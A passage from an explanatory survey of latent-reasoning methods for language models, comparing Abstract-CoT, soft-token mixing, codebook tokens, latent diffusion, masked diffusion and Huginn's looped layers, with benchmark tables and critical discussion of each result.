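Ramji and colleagues tested the method on MATH-500 (500 competition problems), AlpacaEval (general requests, where a judging model compares each answer with a reference answer) and HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several articles). The table shows scores for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with the average number of generated tokens, including the answer, in brackets.

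| Method | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.4 (1,205) | 52.4 (322) | 51.1 (527) |
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 85.8 (394) | 54.9 (298) | 51.3 (331) |
| Fine-tuning on written reasoning, then GRPO | 92.6 (1,671) | 58.4 (496) | 58.1 (735) |
| Stepwise Internalization | 88.6 (169) | 55.3 (245) | 52.7 (136) |
| Pause tokens | 78.6 (142) | 46.7 (212) | 49.0 (173) |
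| Abstract-CoT, warm-up and GRPO | 90.8 (144) | 60.8 (225) | 58.8 (171) |
| Abstract-CoT, warm-up only | 88.0 (173) | 55.9 (251) | 53.7 (174) |
| Abstract-CoT, GRPO only | 82.0 (118) | 50.4 (229) | 49.0 (149) |

On MATH-500, Abstract-CoT solved nine fewer problems than the model trained to reason in writing, but it generated 144 tokens instead of 1,671, the 11.6-fold reduction reported in the paper's abstract. On AlpacaEval and HotpotQA, it scored slightly higher than that model with 2.2 and 4.3 times fewer tokens, respectively. Results were similar on Qwen3-32B, where Abstract-CoT scored 94.6% on MATH-500 and written reasoning scored 95.0%. Both stages were needed, since GRPO without the warm-up left the model slightly worse than the original.

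The team switched off Qwen3's built-in thinking mode, so these figures don't compare Abstract-CoT with the longest written reasoning the model can produce. MATH-500 also left little room for improvement. Fine-tuning on answers alone scored 85.8%, and written reasoning with GRPO added 6.8 points to that, while Abstract-CoT added 5.0. Some of these gains may come from GRPO improving the answers directly, but the table has no answer-only model trained with GRPO to test this.

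An experiment that varied the vocabulary size comes closest to such a control. With one symbol, the abstract tokens are effectively pause tokens that have had the full training. Scores rose as the vocabulary grew from 1 to about 64 symbols, then levelled off or fell slightly by 512. Having different symbols to choose from therefore seems to help more than the extra positions alone.

Some of the reasoning also reappears in the answer. When the model had to sum n²/2ⁿ over all positive n, it wrote its symbols and then an answer that named the general formula, substituted ½ and got 6. Another problem asked how many five-digit multiples of 5 have digits that add up to 20. The model wrote its symbols and then the correct number, 1,116, without any working. The written version had to split the problem into two cases and count 597 numbers in one and 519 in the other.

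On hard problems, the model still generated mostly ordinary text. It used 3,438 tokens per problem on the 2025 AIME, of which at most 128 could be abstract, so nearly all the rest must have been words written after the closing marker. It scored 24.4%, compared with 25.6% for written reasoning, which used 9,343 tokens. The result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is better evidence of compression. The model scored 50.5% there with 174 tokens, while written reasoning scored 51.5% with 1,382.

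### What the symbols might mean

If the symbols form a kind of language, their order should matter. On MATH-500, shuffling them lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 82.8%, and shuffling the lines of a written chain of thought lowered it from 92.6% to 81.6%. The two drops aren't comparable, because one test moved single symbols and the other moved whole lines. Cutting the abstract reasoning off after 32 symbols lowered accuracy to 84.6%. The model evidently responds to the order of the symbols, but shuffling could hurt accuracy even if the original order carried little meaning, because shuffled sequences are unlike anything the model saw in training.

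After GRPO, the model also used some symbols far more often than others. Symbol F was by far the most common, and frequency fell with rank roughly as a power law, as it does for words in natural languages. The imbalance developed during training, which began with every symbol equally likely. Ramji and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model reuses some symbols for common concepts and keeps others for rare ones.

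The imbalance shows that the model stopped choosing symbols uniformly, but not that F stands for anything. The model trains repeatedly on sequences it generated, which can make a common symbol more common whatever its role, and F could as easily be a filler as a frequent concept. With only 64 ranks, it's also hard to distinguish a power law from other lopsided distributions. Finding out what F does would require replacing it in particular places and checking whether the answers change consistently.

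### Codes that stand for text

*Token Assorted* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) builds each abstract token from a specific stretch of written reasoning, whereas the symbols of Abstract-CoT don't correspond to any particular words. *Token Assorted* trains a vector-quantized autoencoder. The encoder turns 16 text tokens into one vector, a codebook replaces that vector with the nearest of 1,024 stored vectors, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the original text from the stored vector and the question. The number of the stored vector becomes the abstract token.

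A choice among 1,024 codes carries 10 bits, whereas 16 text tokens can carry up to 17 bits each. The code can therefore record only roughly what the passage says, and the decoder has to fill in the rest from the question and from its knowledge of typical solutions.

The team then replaced the beginning of each written solution with codes and kept the rest as text. The length of the replaced part varied at random between training examples, from nothing to the first 256 tokens. The table compares this method with ordinary written reasoning and with a version that replaced the whole solution. Scores are averages over seven sets of maths problems, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets where the paper gives it.

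| Model | Written reasoning | Codes, then text | Codes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.1 (655) | 17.8 (518) | 5.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.2 (643) | 28.1 (514) | 11.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.4 (579) | 37.9 (514) | 15.0 |

Across the three models, the mixed version used about 17% fewer tokens than written reasoning and scored higher. The most striking gain, from 16.7% to 30.0% on questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, amounts to only four more correct answers because the test has 30 questions. The gains on larger test sets are more reliable, such as the 8-billion-parameter model's improvement from 80.1% to 84.1% on GSM8K.

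Replacing the entire solution reduced accuracy by more than half, and replacing it gradually, as in Coconut's curriculum, hardly helped. Su and colleagues think the remaining text helps the model interpret the unfamiliar codes. Abstract-CoT, which uses a masked warm-up, later managed without such text on most problems. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) extends the codebook idea to images, converting intermediate pictures into codes that a model generates alongside text.

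### How to average two words

A soft token needs no new vocabulary. With p_k for the model's probability of token k, the next input is

ẽ = Σ_k p_k · e(k)

At the fork near the beginning of the car problem, suppose the two possible first words are "Let", with a probability of 0.6, and "Average", with 0.4. If their embeddings had only two numbers each, (2, 1) and (−1, 3), the soft token would be

ẽ = 0.6 · (2, 1) + 0.4 · (−1, 3) = (0.8, 1.8)

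Sampling would have fed the model either (2, 1) or (−1, 3). The soft token lies on the line between them, closer to "Let". If the probabilities had been 0.99 and 0.01, it would have been almost identical to the embedding of "Let", so soft tokens differ noticeably from word embeddings only where the model is uncertain.

Zhang and colleagues justify the average as an approximation. Suppose the model would reach the right answer with probability 0.9 after "Let" and 0.7 after "Average". Its overall chance is then 0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.7 = 0.82. A single run on the averaged embedding would give the same 0.82 if the model's output changed linearly as its input moved from one word to the other. But transformers aren't linear, and the method repeats the approximation at every step, so errors can build up. A soft token stays within the region that the word embeddings span, but *SofT-GRPO* (2025) cautions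 that models can't interpret every point in that region equally well. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* disputes that a model given mixtures follows several lines of reasoning at once.

### Soft Thinking without training

Soft Thinking, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses soft tokens in an existing model without changing its weights. It averages only the most probable 5 to 30 tokens at each step, and it returns to ordinary sampling for the answer. Because the model never saw mixtures in training, it can fall into repeating itself. A rule called Cold Stop therefore monitors the entropy of the probabilities,

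H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

which is zero when the model is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. When the entropy has stayed below a threshold for a set number of steps, between 128 and 1,024, the program ends the reasoning and asks for the answer.

With Cold Stop, the average score of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, on four sets of maths and science questions rose from 83.8% to 86.3%, and its correct solutions became 11.6% shorter. The gains on two larger or differently trained models were 1.1 and 1.7 points. An experiment on QwQ-32B shows where the improvement came from (accuracy in per cent; LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems):

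| Input at each reasoning step | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled word | 76.9 | 62.0 |
| Hidden state, without training | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Plain average of the top five embeddings | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| Soft token | 73.3 | 57.0 |
| Soft token with Cold Stop | 83.3 | 62.7 |

Weighting by probability matters, since a plain average fails almost completely. But soft tokens without Cold Stop did worse than ordinary words on both tests, so the gain depends on stopping early. The comparison would be fairer if ordinary written reasoning also had a stopping rule. Zhang and colleagues also report the best of several combinations of threshold and step count, and the AIME has only 30 problems, so solving one more adds 3.3 points.

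Other teams have found smaller effects or none. Wang, Duan and Du (2025), in *Improving Latent Reasoning in LLMs via Soft Concept Mixing*, ran the official Soft Thinking code with its default settings on four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Soft Thinking lowered the average score over five benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.0 points on three models and raised it by 0.2 on the fourth. These models were much smaller than those in the original experiments, and smaller models may handle unfamiliar inputs less well. But the original gains were small enough that tuning could explain much of them.

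### Training on mixtures

Soft Concept Mixing, which Wang and colleagues propose as a remedy, exposes the model to mixtures during training. The model still writes words, but before it samples each one, the program adds the soft token to the top-layer hidden state:

h′ = h + ẽ

The model then uses h′ to sample the next word. The output is still a sequence of sampled words, so GRPO applies without difficulty. The reward is 1 for a correct answer plus 0.25 for each of four formatting tags.

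The right baseline is plain GRPO on written reasoning, which Soft Concept Mixing beat by 0.5 to 1.1 points on average across five benchmarks, depending on the model. On three of the four models, much of that gain comes from solving one more AIME problem than plain GRPO, which adds about 0.7 points to the average. For the Llama model, this is more than the entire 0.5-point gain, so its average over the other four benchmarks was lower than plain GRPO's.

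### Switching when the model is uncertain

If soft tokens matter only at forks, a model could use words everywhere else. *Beyond Tokens*, by Lv, Wang and colleagues, describes DyLaR, a method that switches in this way without any training. The model samples a word when the entropy is below 0.1 and takes a latent step otherwise. Two candidate words with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give an entropy of 0.67, using natural logarithms, so the fork in the car problem would trigger a latent step. If the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy would be 0.06 and the model would write a word.

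DyLaR also tries to recover what the average leaves out. It computes the soft token c₀, subtracts it from the hidden state h, and passes the remainder through the output layer as though it were a hidden state. This gives a second set of probabilities and a second average, c₁. After one more repetition, the next input is

ĉ = c₀ + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂

where the weights are at most about 1.1 and 0.4. The total weight exceeds 1, so the result can leave the region that word embeddings span. It's less clear why the subtraction should isolate missing meaning. As Zhang and colleagues point out, hidden states and input embeddings occupy different spaces in most models with more than 7 billion parameters.

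On four sets of knowledge questions, DyLaR raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 48.2% to 53.2% and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 50.3% to 54.1%. On science and maths the gains were 1.7 and 2.1 points. Correct answers took 9% to 18% fewer tokens, but computing time, apparently for the same number of steps, rose by about 5%. Correct written solutions averaged exactly 512 tokens on HotpotQA and, for Llama, exactly 1,024 on MATH-500. These round figures suggest that a length limit cut the solutions off, which would favour any method that reaches its answer sooner.

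The added remainders accounted for most of the gain on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B scored 28.4% with written reasoning, 29.6% with plain averages and 36.1% with the complete method. Removing switching from the complete method lowered the score to 32.1%, so latent steps seem to reduce accuracy at positions where the model is already confident.

*SwiReasoning* (2025) also switches without training, but it tracks how entropy changes over a block of text and limits the number of switches. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) trains the model to switch. It inserts latent steps into the training text wherever the model gave the correct next token a low probability, and the model learns from those examples when to take them.

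### Symbols or mixtures

Discrete symbols are easier to use in reinforcement learning. A model can sample several different runs of abstract tokens for the same question, and each run has a probability that GRPO can raise or lower. A soft token is computed directly from the model's token probabilities, so repeating the question gives the same reasoning every time. *DLaR* (2026) lists several kinds of random noise that researchers add to soft tokens to get different attempts. The noise makes training possible but adds another setting to tune.

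Mixtures are easier to add to an existing model. Soft Thinking and DyLaR only require changing the program that runs the model, whereas Abstract-CoT required 600,000 training examples for its warm-up and up to 32 high-end processors for reinforcement learning. Once trained, however, an Abstract-CoT model generates ordinary discrete tokens, and standard software can restrict which ones it picks. Abstract-CoT also saved far more tokens on MATH-500 than either mixture method saved in its own tests.

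Soft tokens are the easiest to read, because each one is a list of words with probabilities. For 43 × 34, Zhang and colleagues took the most probable word at each step and got a normal-looking solution. Nearly all the probability was on one token during calculations, but it was spread out where the model was choosing whether to multiply by 4 or by 30 first. Showing only the most probable words omits the alternatives that distinguish a soft token from a word. When DyLaR's reasoning about the heaviest planet is displayed this way, it includes the ungrammatical phrase "we the Sun is not a planet".

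*Token Assorted* includes a decoder that turns its codes back into text, which Su and colleagues offer as an answer to safety concerns. But each code holds only 10 bits and the decoder also sees the question, so fluent output could come more from the decoder than from the code. Abstract-CoT has no decoder. One of its examples asks for the height of a triangle from corner A to side b, which is impossible under the usual labelling because A lies on b. Both models answered 12, but the one that reasoned in words first wrote that the question made no sense as posed and explained how it would reinterpret it. The one that reasoned in symbols relabelled the side without comment.

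## Exploring concepts in an order other than that of the text

A written solution puts its steps in a sequence, and a model that writes one fixes each word before it works out the next. Researchers often argue that latent reasoning frees a model from this order, but they mean at least three different things by it:

- The model considers several paths at once, for instance by keeping both ways of starting the car problem open.
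- The model revises an earlier step after working on a later one, as if it went back to subtract the 30-minute rest once the distance came out too long.
- The model settles what a passage will say before it chooses the words.

A model can do any one of these without the others. For example, Coconut's continuous thoughts may hold several paths, but Coconut can't revise a thought after computing it.

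### Several paths in one thought

The best-known evidence for parallel search comes from ProsQA, a dataset in which a model must find a path through a network of statements. Hao and colleagues inserted the closing marker early, after one or two continuous thoughts, so Coconut had to write the remaining steps in words. They calculated the probability of each concept the model might write next by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in its name.

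In one problem, the statements link Alex to four invented categories, lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus. After one thought, lempus had the highest probability, at 0.33. After two, the most probable category was rorpus, at 0.87, which follows from grimpus and not from lempus. A greedy search would have committed to lempus, so Hao and colleagues conclude that the model had kept grimpus as an option, as a breadth-first search would. The model solved the problem when it had two thoughts before it had to start writing, but with only one, its path ended at an irrelevant category.

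Across the test set, the probabilities were spread over several candidates after the first thought and more concentrated after the second. The model's evaluations were also more accurate for categories near the end of the network than for those near the start. This would explain why delaying a decision helps, since an early branch is hard to assess until the search has almost reached the end of it.

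However, any language model spreads probability over several words when it is uncertain, and 0.33 is not far above the 0.25 that random guessing would give each of four candidates. A model that worked backwards from the target could also start out uncertain and end up confident. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) accordingly describes parallel breadth-first exploration as a hypothesis about latent steps. The ProsQA scores don't show whether the hypothesis is true, because the versions of Coconut without continuous thoughts scored almost as well.

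### A search worked through

A transformer can carry out such a search in principle. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, studied graph reachability, in which the prompt lists one-way links between nodes, a starting node and two possible destinations. Exactly one destination is reachable, and the model has to say which. In their construction, the thought after c steps is

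t_c = (1/√|V_c|) · Σ_{v in V_c} u_v

where V_c is the set of nodes that can be reached within c steps, |V_c| is the number of nodes in it, and u_v is the embedding of node v. The embeddings are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and the inner product of any two different ones is zero. A single vector can therefore hold many nodes without mixing them up.

Take these seven links, with R as the start and F and H as the possible destinations:

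R→A, R→B, A→C, B→D, B→E, D→F, G→H

| Thought | Nodes it contains | Weight of each node |
|---|---|---|
| t₀ | R | 1 |
| t₁ | R, A, B | 0.58 |
| t₂ | R, A, B, C, D, E | 0.41 |
| t₃ | R, A, B, C, D, E, F | 0.38 |

At t₂, the search has just reached nodes C, D and E, which form its frontier, and the vector contains all three. A written chain of thought has to name one node at a time, so it might follow A to C, reach a dead end and return to B.

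Two layers are enough to compute each thought from the one before. The first layer's attention copies the two ends of each link onto a marker token that follows the link in the prompt. The second layer's attention compares the current thought with the source of every link. For t₁, the inner product is 0.58 for links that start at R, A or B, and zero for links that start at D or G. Attention therefore selects the first five links and adds their targets to the thought. The feed-forward step then removes nodes whose weight is below a threshold and gives the others equal weights, and normalisation rescales the vector to length 1. After t₃, the model compares the thought with both destinations. The inner product is 0.38 for F and zero for H, so the model answers F.

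According to the theorem, one set of weights solves every such problem, up to a maximum number of nodes and a maximum input length. The model needs D thoughts, where D is the graph's diameter, the largest number of links on a shortest route between two nodes. The best known method for a written chain of thought in a transformer of fixed depth takes on the order of n² steps for n nodes. A graph with 100 nodes and a diameter of 10 would therefore take 10 thoughts, compared with roughly 10,000 written steps. But Zhu and colleagues did not prove that written reasoning needs that many steps, and they leave a lower bound to future work.

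The assumptions also limit what the theorem implies for language. Exactly orthonormal embeddings need at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, but language models have far more tokens than dimensions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that nearly orthogonal vectors would be enough in practice. The theorem also assumes that every node has its own token and that the prompt lists every link, whereas the car problem doesn't come with a list of permitted next steps. Finally, the model reports which destination is reachable but not the route, and in many problems the user wants the route.

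### What small trained models do

Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA problems that take three or four steps, with one token for each node. With continuous thoughts, it solved almost all of them. With written reasoning, it solved about 75% and a 12-layer model solved 83%. Guessing would give 50%.

The model's attention resembled the construction's. At the first step, links from reachable nodes received an average attention score of 2.12, compared with 0.04 for other links. By the fourth step, links on the correct path received 2.23, while all links from reachable nodes averaged 0.29. The model therefore seems to search broadly at first and then narrow its search, whereas the construction weights all reachable nodes equally.

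The training solutions showed only the correct path, so they may have taught the model to favour it. To check, the team trained another model to predict a random frontier node at each stage. It was just as accurate and distributed its weight similarly. The original model's thoughts also represented other paths, even though it had not been trained on examples of them. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation based on a simplified two-layer model. The score for how strongly the model follows links from its current nodes stays bounded during training, which keeps it from committing to one branch too early.

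These results make parallel search plausible in a small model built for graphs, but pretrained language models may behave differently. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) cites work by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues in which Coconut's superposition collapsed after fine-tuning.

### Revising a block of thoughts

Diffusion models, which are best known for generating images, start from random noise and remove it in small steps. *LaDiR* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same process to latent thoughts. All the positions in a block change at every step, so the beginning can still change after the end has taken shape.

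LaDiR first trains a variational autoencoder to represent thoughts as vectors. An encoder turns each sentence of a written solution into a block of vectors, and a decoder learns to rebuild the sentence from them. During training, LaDiR adds noise to the vectors and replaces 30% of the encoder's input tokens with random ones, so that small errors in a vector don't change its meaning much.

The reasoning model then learns to turn noise into such blocks by flow matching. If z₀ is a clean block and ε is random noise, the training input at noise level t is

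z_t = (1 − t)·z₀ + t·ε

and the model learns to predict the direction from the clean block to the noise:

L_FM = E‖u(z_t, t) − (ε − z₀)‖²

where u is the model's prediction and E is the average over examples, noise levels and noise samples. Suppose a block had only one number, with z₀ = 2 and ε = −1. Halfway, at t = 0.5, the input is 0.5 and the correct direction is −3. Moving half a unit against that direction gives 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, the clean value. In practice, the same noisy input could have come from many different solutions, so the model predicts an average direction and has to take many small steps, correcting its course as the noise falls.

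At run time, LaDiR works as follows:

1. The program places a marker after the question and fills a block with random noise, at t = 1.
2. The model reads the question, any finished blocks and the noisy block, and predicts a direction for every position in the block.
3. The program moves the whole block a small step against that direction, z_{t−Δt} = z_t − Δt·u(z_t, t), and repeats steps 2 and 3 until t = 0.
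4. The model decides whether to start another block or to write the answer in ordinary tokens.

The full training objective adds two terms to L_FM, one for predicting the answer's tokens and one for the decision in step 4. The model first trains with correct blocks from the encoder. It then trains on blocks it has generated, with gradients from the answer flowing back through the denoising steps. Without this second stage, its average score on seven sets of maths problems was 27.9% instead of 43.5%. Kang and colleagues attribute the lower score to errors that build up from block to block.

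An example from Countdown shows the revision at work. In this game, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, here 43, 9, 54 and 25 to make 81. The team decoded the block at several noise levels:

| Noise level t | Decoded text |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 43+8=51, 54−24=30, 51+30=81 |
| 0.6 | 43+9=52, 54−27=27, 52+27=79 |
| 0.4 | 43+9=52, 54−25=29, 52+30=82 |
| 0.25 | 43+9=52, 54−25=29, 52+29=81 |

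At t = 0.8, the arithmetic is correct and the last line reaches the target, but 8 and 24 are not among the given numbers. The model had found the right operations (add one pair, subtract the other, add the results) before it had the right numbers, and it changed the first equation after drafting the last. In a written chain of thought, the model could make such a correction only by adding more text.

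All three equations here evidently share one block. In LaDiR's maths solutions, each sentence has its own block, and the model finishes one block before starting the next. It can revise the parts of a sentence together but can't return to an earlier sentence, so its maths scores are weak evidence that revising earlier steps helps. *LaDi-RL* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to LaDiR, uses one large block for the whole solution, so the model can return to earlier sentences.

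### What revision gains

On the seven sets of maths problems, LaDiR's 43.5% compares with 41.3% for the same Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned on written reasoning, and with 31.9% for Coconut. On GSM8K, LaDiR and written reasoning were level at about 85%. The differences are much larger on Countdown (percentages of problems solved, with one attempt or with the best of 100):

| Model | Four numbers, 1 attempt | Four numbers, 100 attempts | Five numbers, 1 attempt | Five numbers, 100 attempts |
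|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, written reasoning | 46.7 | 65.3 | 8.9 | 15.4 |
| LLaDA 8B, diffusion over tokens | 51.2 | 75.2 | 34.4 | 45.2 |
| MGDM, small diffusion model for this task | 91.5 | 95.2 | 46.6 | 70.4 |
| LaDiR | 76.6 | 96.4 | 38.5 | 75.2 |

LLaDA and MGDM also refine many positions together, but with ordinary tokens. On Countdown, MGDM beat LaDiR when each had one attempt, and LLaDA came close to LaDiR on problems with five numbers. Much of the advantage there therefore seems to come from refining a solution as a whole, which doesn't require latent thoughts. LaDiR's own strength is the variety of its attempts. It starts them from different noise and pushes their vectors apart during the early steps, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds. Each path is a separate block, whereas Zhu and colleagues' construction holds several paths in a single vector.

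Increasing the number of denoising steps from 5 to 10 also raised LaDiR's average maths score by 11.7 points, and going from 10 to 50 added another 9.8. But each step is a forward pass, and most sentences would take fewer than 50 passes to write token by token.

Ouali and colleagues found that further refinement can improve a model's latent reasoning much more than its answers. Their system, FLaRe, represents a whole solution as eight vectors and denoises them together, so any step of the solution can change until the end. They measured accuracy in two ways, by letting the model answer from the vectors and by decoding the vectors into a written solution and reading off the result. When they increased computation from a tenth to half of what written reasoning uses, the accuracy of the decoded solutions rose by 24.2 points, but that of the model's own answers rose by only 1.8. With two denoising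 steps, the model's own answers reached 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning on GSM8K.

FLaRe shows that better training can greatly improve latent diffusion. With Llama-3.2-1B, it scored 59.1% on GSM8K, compared with 40.6% for LaDiR, 55.6% for CODI and 62.5% for written reasoning. One useful change was to train on several different solutions to each question, because diffusion models tend to memorise the solution when the data contains only one.

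### Planning a passage before wording it

A model could also decide what to say before choosing the words. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) argues that tokens are too small a unit, since people reason in ideas and sentences, and that the most likely next token need not begin the most likely passage. It also cites evidence that ordinary transformers encode some information about later tokens. In the language model GPT-J-6B, a single hidden state from the middle layers contained enough information to predict two or three tokens in advance.

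*Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (Lovelace, Belardi et al., 2026) gives a language model a separate planning phase. The model, STAR-LDM, reads the text so far, stops, and generates a vector of 768 numbers that represents the meaning of the continuation. It produces this vector from noise in about 50 denoising steps. A small network then turns the vector into eight vectors that act as a prompt, and the model writes the continuation token by token.

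For training, the team splits ordinary web text at random points. Sentence-T5, an existing encoder, turns the real continuation into a vector z₀, and the program mixes in noise to get z_t = α_t·z₀ + σ_t·ε, where α_t and σ_t set the proportions. The model has to predict both the noise and the words:

L = L_LM + β·E[w_t·‖ε − ε̂(z_t, t, prefix)‖²]

Here ε̂ is the predicted noise, w_t weights the noise levels and β balances the two tasks. L_LM is the usual next-token loss, except that the model also receives the noisy vector when it predicts the continuation. The model learns to rely on the plan only when the noise is low.

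To see what such a plan contributes, Lovelace and colleagues gave the model the opening "I went to the carnival and" along with the vector of a real continuation about winning a pet fish. The vector mainly raised the probability of content words, such as "ring toss" and the fish's name, "Flash". The model can therefore follow a good plan, although this one came from the finished text.

The story experiments evaluate plans that the model makes itself. STAR-LDM, which has 956 million parameters and builds on GPT-2 Large, wrote endings for 200 four-sentence stories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared these with endings by the larger GPT-2 XL and preferred STAR-LDM's more than 70% of the time, both for coherence and for common sense. STAR-LDM's advantage in language quality was smaller, which would make sense if planning improves content more than phrasing.

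STAR-LDM also averaged 47.6% on eight multiple-choice tests, compared with 43.6% for GPT-2 Large. But in these tests Sentence-T5 encodes each candidate answer as a vector and STAR-LDM scores it, so STAR-LDM never generates a plan. Some of the gain may come from the information about meaning that Sentence-T5 already encodes. STAR-LDM scored 13 points higher than GPT-2 Large on CommonsenseQA but 4 points lower on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings.

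### Sentences as the unit of reasoning

Meta's Large Concept Model, from December 2024, encodes each sentence as a vector, predicts the next sentence's vector and decodes that into words. Hao and colleagues describe it as diffusion in a space of sentence embeddings, while Wyatt and colleagues classify it as latent reasoning, alongside Coconut.

*Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence* (2025) adapts an existing token-level model to reason over sentence vectors, and compares two kinds. Semantic embeddings are trained to reconstruct the sentence, so they preserve what it says, while contextual embeddings are trained to predict the next sentence, so they preserve what matters for continuing. For the line "The driving time is 3.5 hours", a semantic embedding would have to record the wording, but a contextual one could keep mainly the number and its use in the next step. Across mathematics, logic,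 common sense and planning, contextual embeddings performed competitively with written reasoning and halved the computation on average. SentenceLens, a tool for inspecting the model, decodes its intermediate states into readable sentences.

*SONAR-LLM* (2025) also predicts sentence embeddings but keeps a training loss on the tokens, which penalises an error in an embedding by how much it affects the words. *Context-level Language Modeling by Learning Predictive Context Embeddings* (2025) predicts a vector for the next chunk of text and uses it to guide the choice of tokens. Its chunks have a fixed number of tokens, so they may not match sentences or ideas.

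Decoding a vector into text can introduce errors, which matter more in a calculation than in a story. Ouali and colleagues found that eight vectors were enough to exactly rebuild 98.5% of solutions containing only arithmetic, but 43.8% of those written in full sentences. A predicted vector is also never exactly the one an encoder would produce. When the team trained the encoder and decoder without added noise, a vector close to the right one could decode to the right plan with the wrong numbers, such as 3.6 hours instead of 3.5 in the car problem, which would make every later step wrong.

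Storing more detail by using 32 vectors instead of eight did not solve this. The decoder rebuilt 99.4% of solutions, up from 96.8%, but the model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 47.1% to 25.4% because it had more detail to predict correctly. Adding noise during training made reconstruction slightly worse but raised accuracy by about three points. Lovelace and colleagues likewise add a little noise to each finished plan so that the model treats it as approximate.

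### Writing the answer first

When a format requires the answer to come before the reasoning, an ordinary model has to commit to an answer before it has written any steps. Masked diffusion models such as LLaDA can avoid this. They start with a full-length text in which every token is hidden, predict all the hidden tokens at once, keep the most probable predictions and repeat this for the rest.

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, tested this with ReasonOrderQA, a set of 1,000 problems. Each one hides three or four numbers in a passage of about 1,000 tokens and asks for the result of a formula, from X + Y + Z at the easiest level to (X − Y × Z) × W at the hardest. The team asked for the reasoning first or the answer first (accuracy in per cent):

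| Model and order of fixing tokens | Reasoning first | Answer first | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary generation | 91.8 | 29.4 | 68% |
| LLaDA, most confident first | 69.0 | 57.3 | 17% |
| LLaDA, random order | 60.1 | 51.1 | 15% |
| LLaDA, left to right | 64.0 | 47.2 | 26% |

LLaDA was the weaker model when the reasoning came first, but its performance fell much less when the order changed. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the confidence rule, which delays difficult tokens. LLaDA filled in the answer after about 10 of 256 steps at the easiest level and after about 203 at the hardest, when most of the reasoning was in place. Despite the delay, it solved only one of the 109 hardest problems.

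The table suggests that the rule is only part of the explanation. Random order was about as robust, and even when LLaDA had to fix its tokens from left to right, it lost far less than Qwen. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points to another mechanism. At every step, a masked diffusion model also computes predictions for tokens it hasn't fixed yet, and these can inform the token it is about to fix. LLaDA could therefore draw on a rough version of the reasoning even when it had written only the answer.

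Training matters as well as architecture. Dream, a diffusion model built from the weights of an ordinary language model, lost about 46% of its accuracy on GSM8K when the answer came before the reasoning, while LLaDA lost about 4%. LLaDA was less robust to this order when the answer was about as easy to predict as the steps leading to it, and when it could generate 256 tokens instead of 64.

The experiment concerns the order in which a model fixes tokens, which may differ from the order in which it works out ideas. A number can influence the answer before its token appears, and one idea may span many tokens. LLaDA's finished text also contains its reasoning in ordinary words, unlike the output of a model that reasons in continuous thoughts. A rule in the decoding program determines the token order. Training affects this order only indirectly, through the model's confidence, and never rewards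 the model for choosing a good place to start.

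## Adding hidden computation by looping layers

A model with recurrent depth runs the same layers repeatedly with the same weights, so it can do more computation without being larger. It outputs ordinary text and can still write a chain of thought.

### Huginn: a core that repeats

The eight-layer model in Quanta Magazine's example is Huginn, which Geiping, McLeish and colleagues released in February 2025 and describe in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It has three parts. Two input layers, the prelude P, turn the text x into vectors e. Four middle layers, the core R, run r times. Two output layers, the coda C, turn the final state into probabilities p for the next token:

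e = P(x)  
s₀ = random noise  
s_i = R(e, s_{i−1}) for i = 1, …, r  
p = C(s_r)

The core receives e again on every loop, so it still has access to the text however long the loop runs. The random starting state encourages the model to settle on the same result regardless of that state. With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

During training, each piece of text gets a random number of loops. The average is 32, but most draws are lower and a few are much higher. The model therefore learns to give sensible predictions at many depths. Gradients flow back through only the last eight loops, which keeps memory use constant. The prelude still learns, because its output enters every loop. Huginn trained on 800 billion tokens of ordinary text, code and scientific writing, and needed no special set of worked solutions. It has 3.5 billion parameters, but training it took about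 as much computation per token as training an ordinary model with 32 billion.

More loops at test time raise accuracy up to a point (per cent correct; guessing gives about 25% in every column):

| Loops | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49.1 | 28.0 | 43.5 | 23.4 | 80.0 |
| 8 | 65.1 | 35.2 | 58.5 | 25.3 | 92.1 |
| 16 | 69.5 | 37.7 | 64.7 | 31.3 | 93.9 |
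| 32 | 69.9 | 38.2 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 93.5 |

The ARC tests and SciQ contain science questions, and MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects. Going from 16 to 32 loops nearly doubles the computation but raises scores by at most about half a point. The score on SciQ, which mostly requires recall, levels off after eight loops. On GSM8K, where Huginn also writes out its steps, it solved none of the problems with one loop and 42.1% of them with 32, under the more lenient of two scoring rules.

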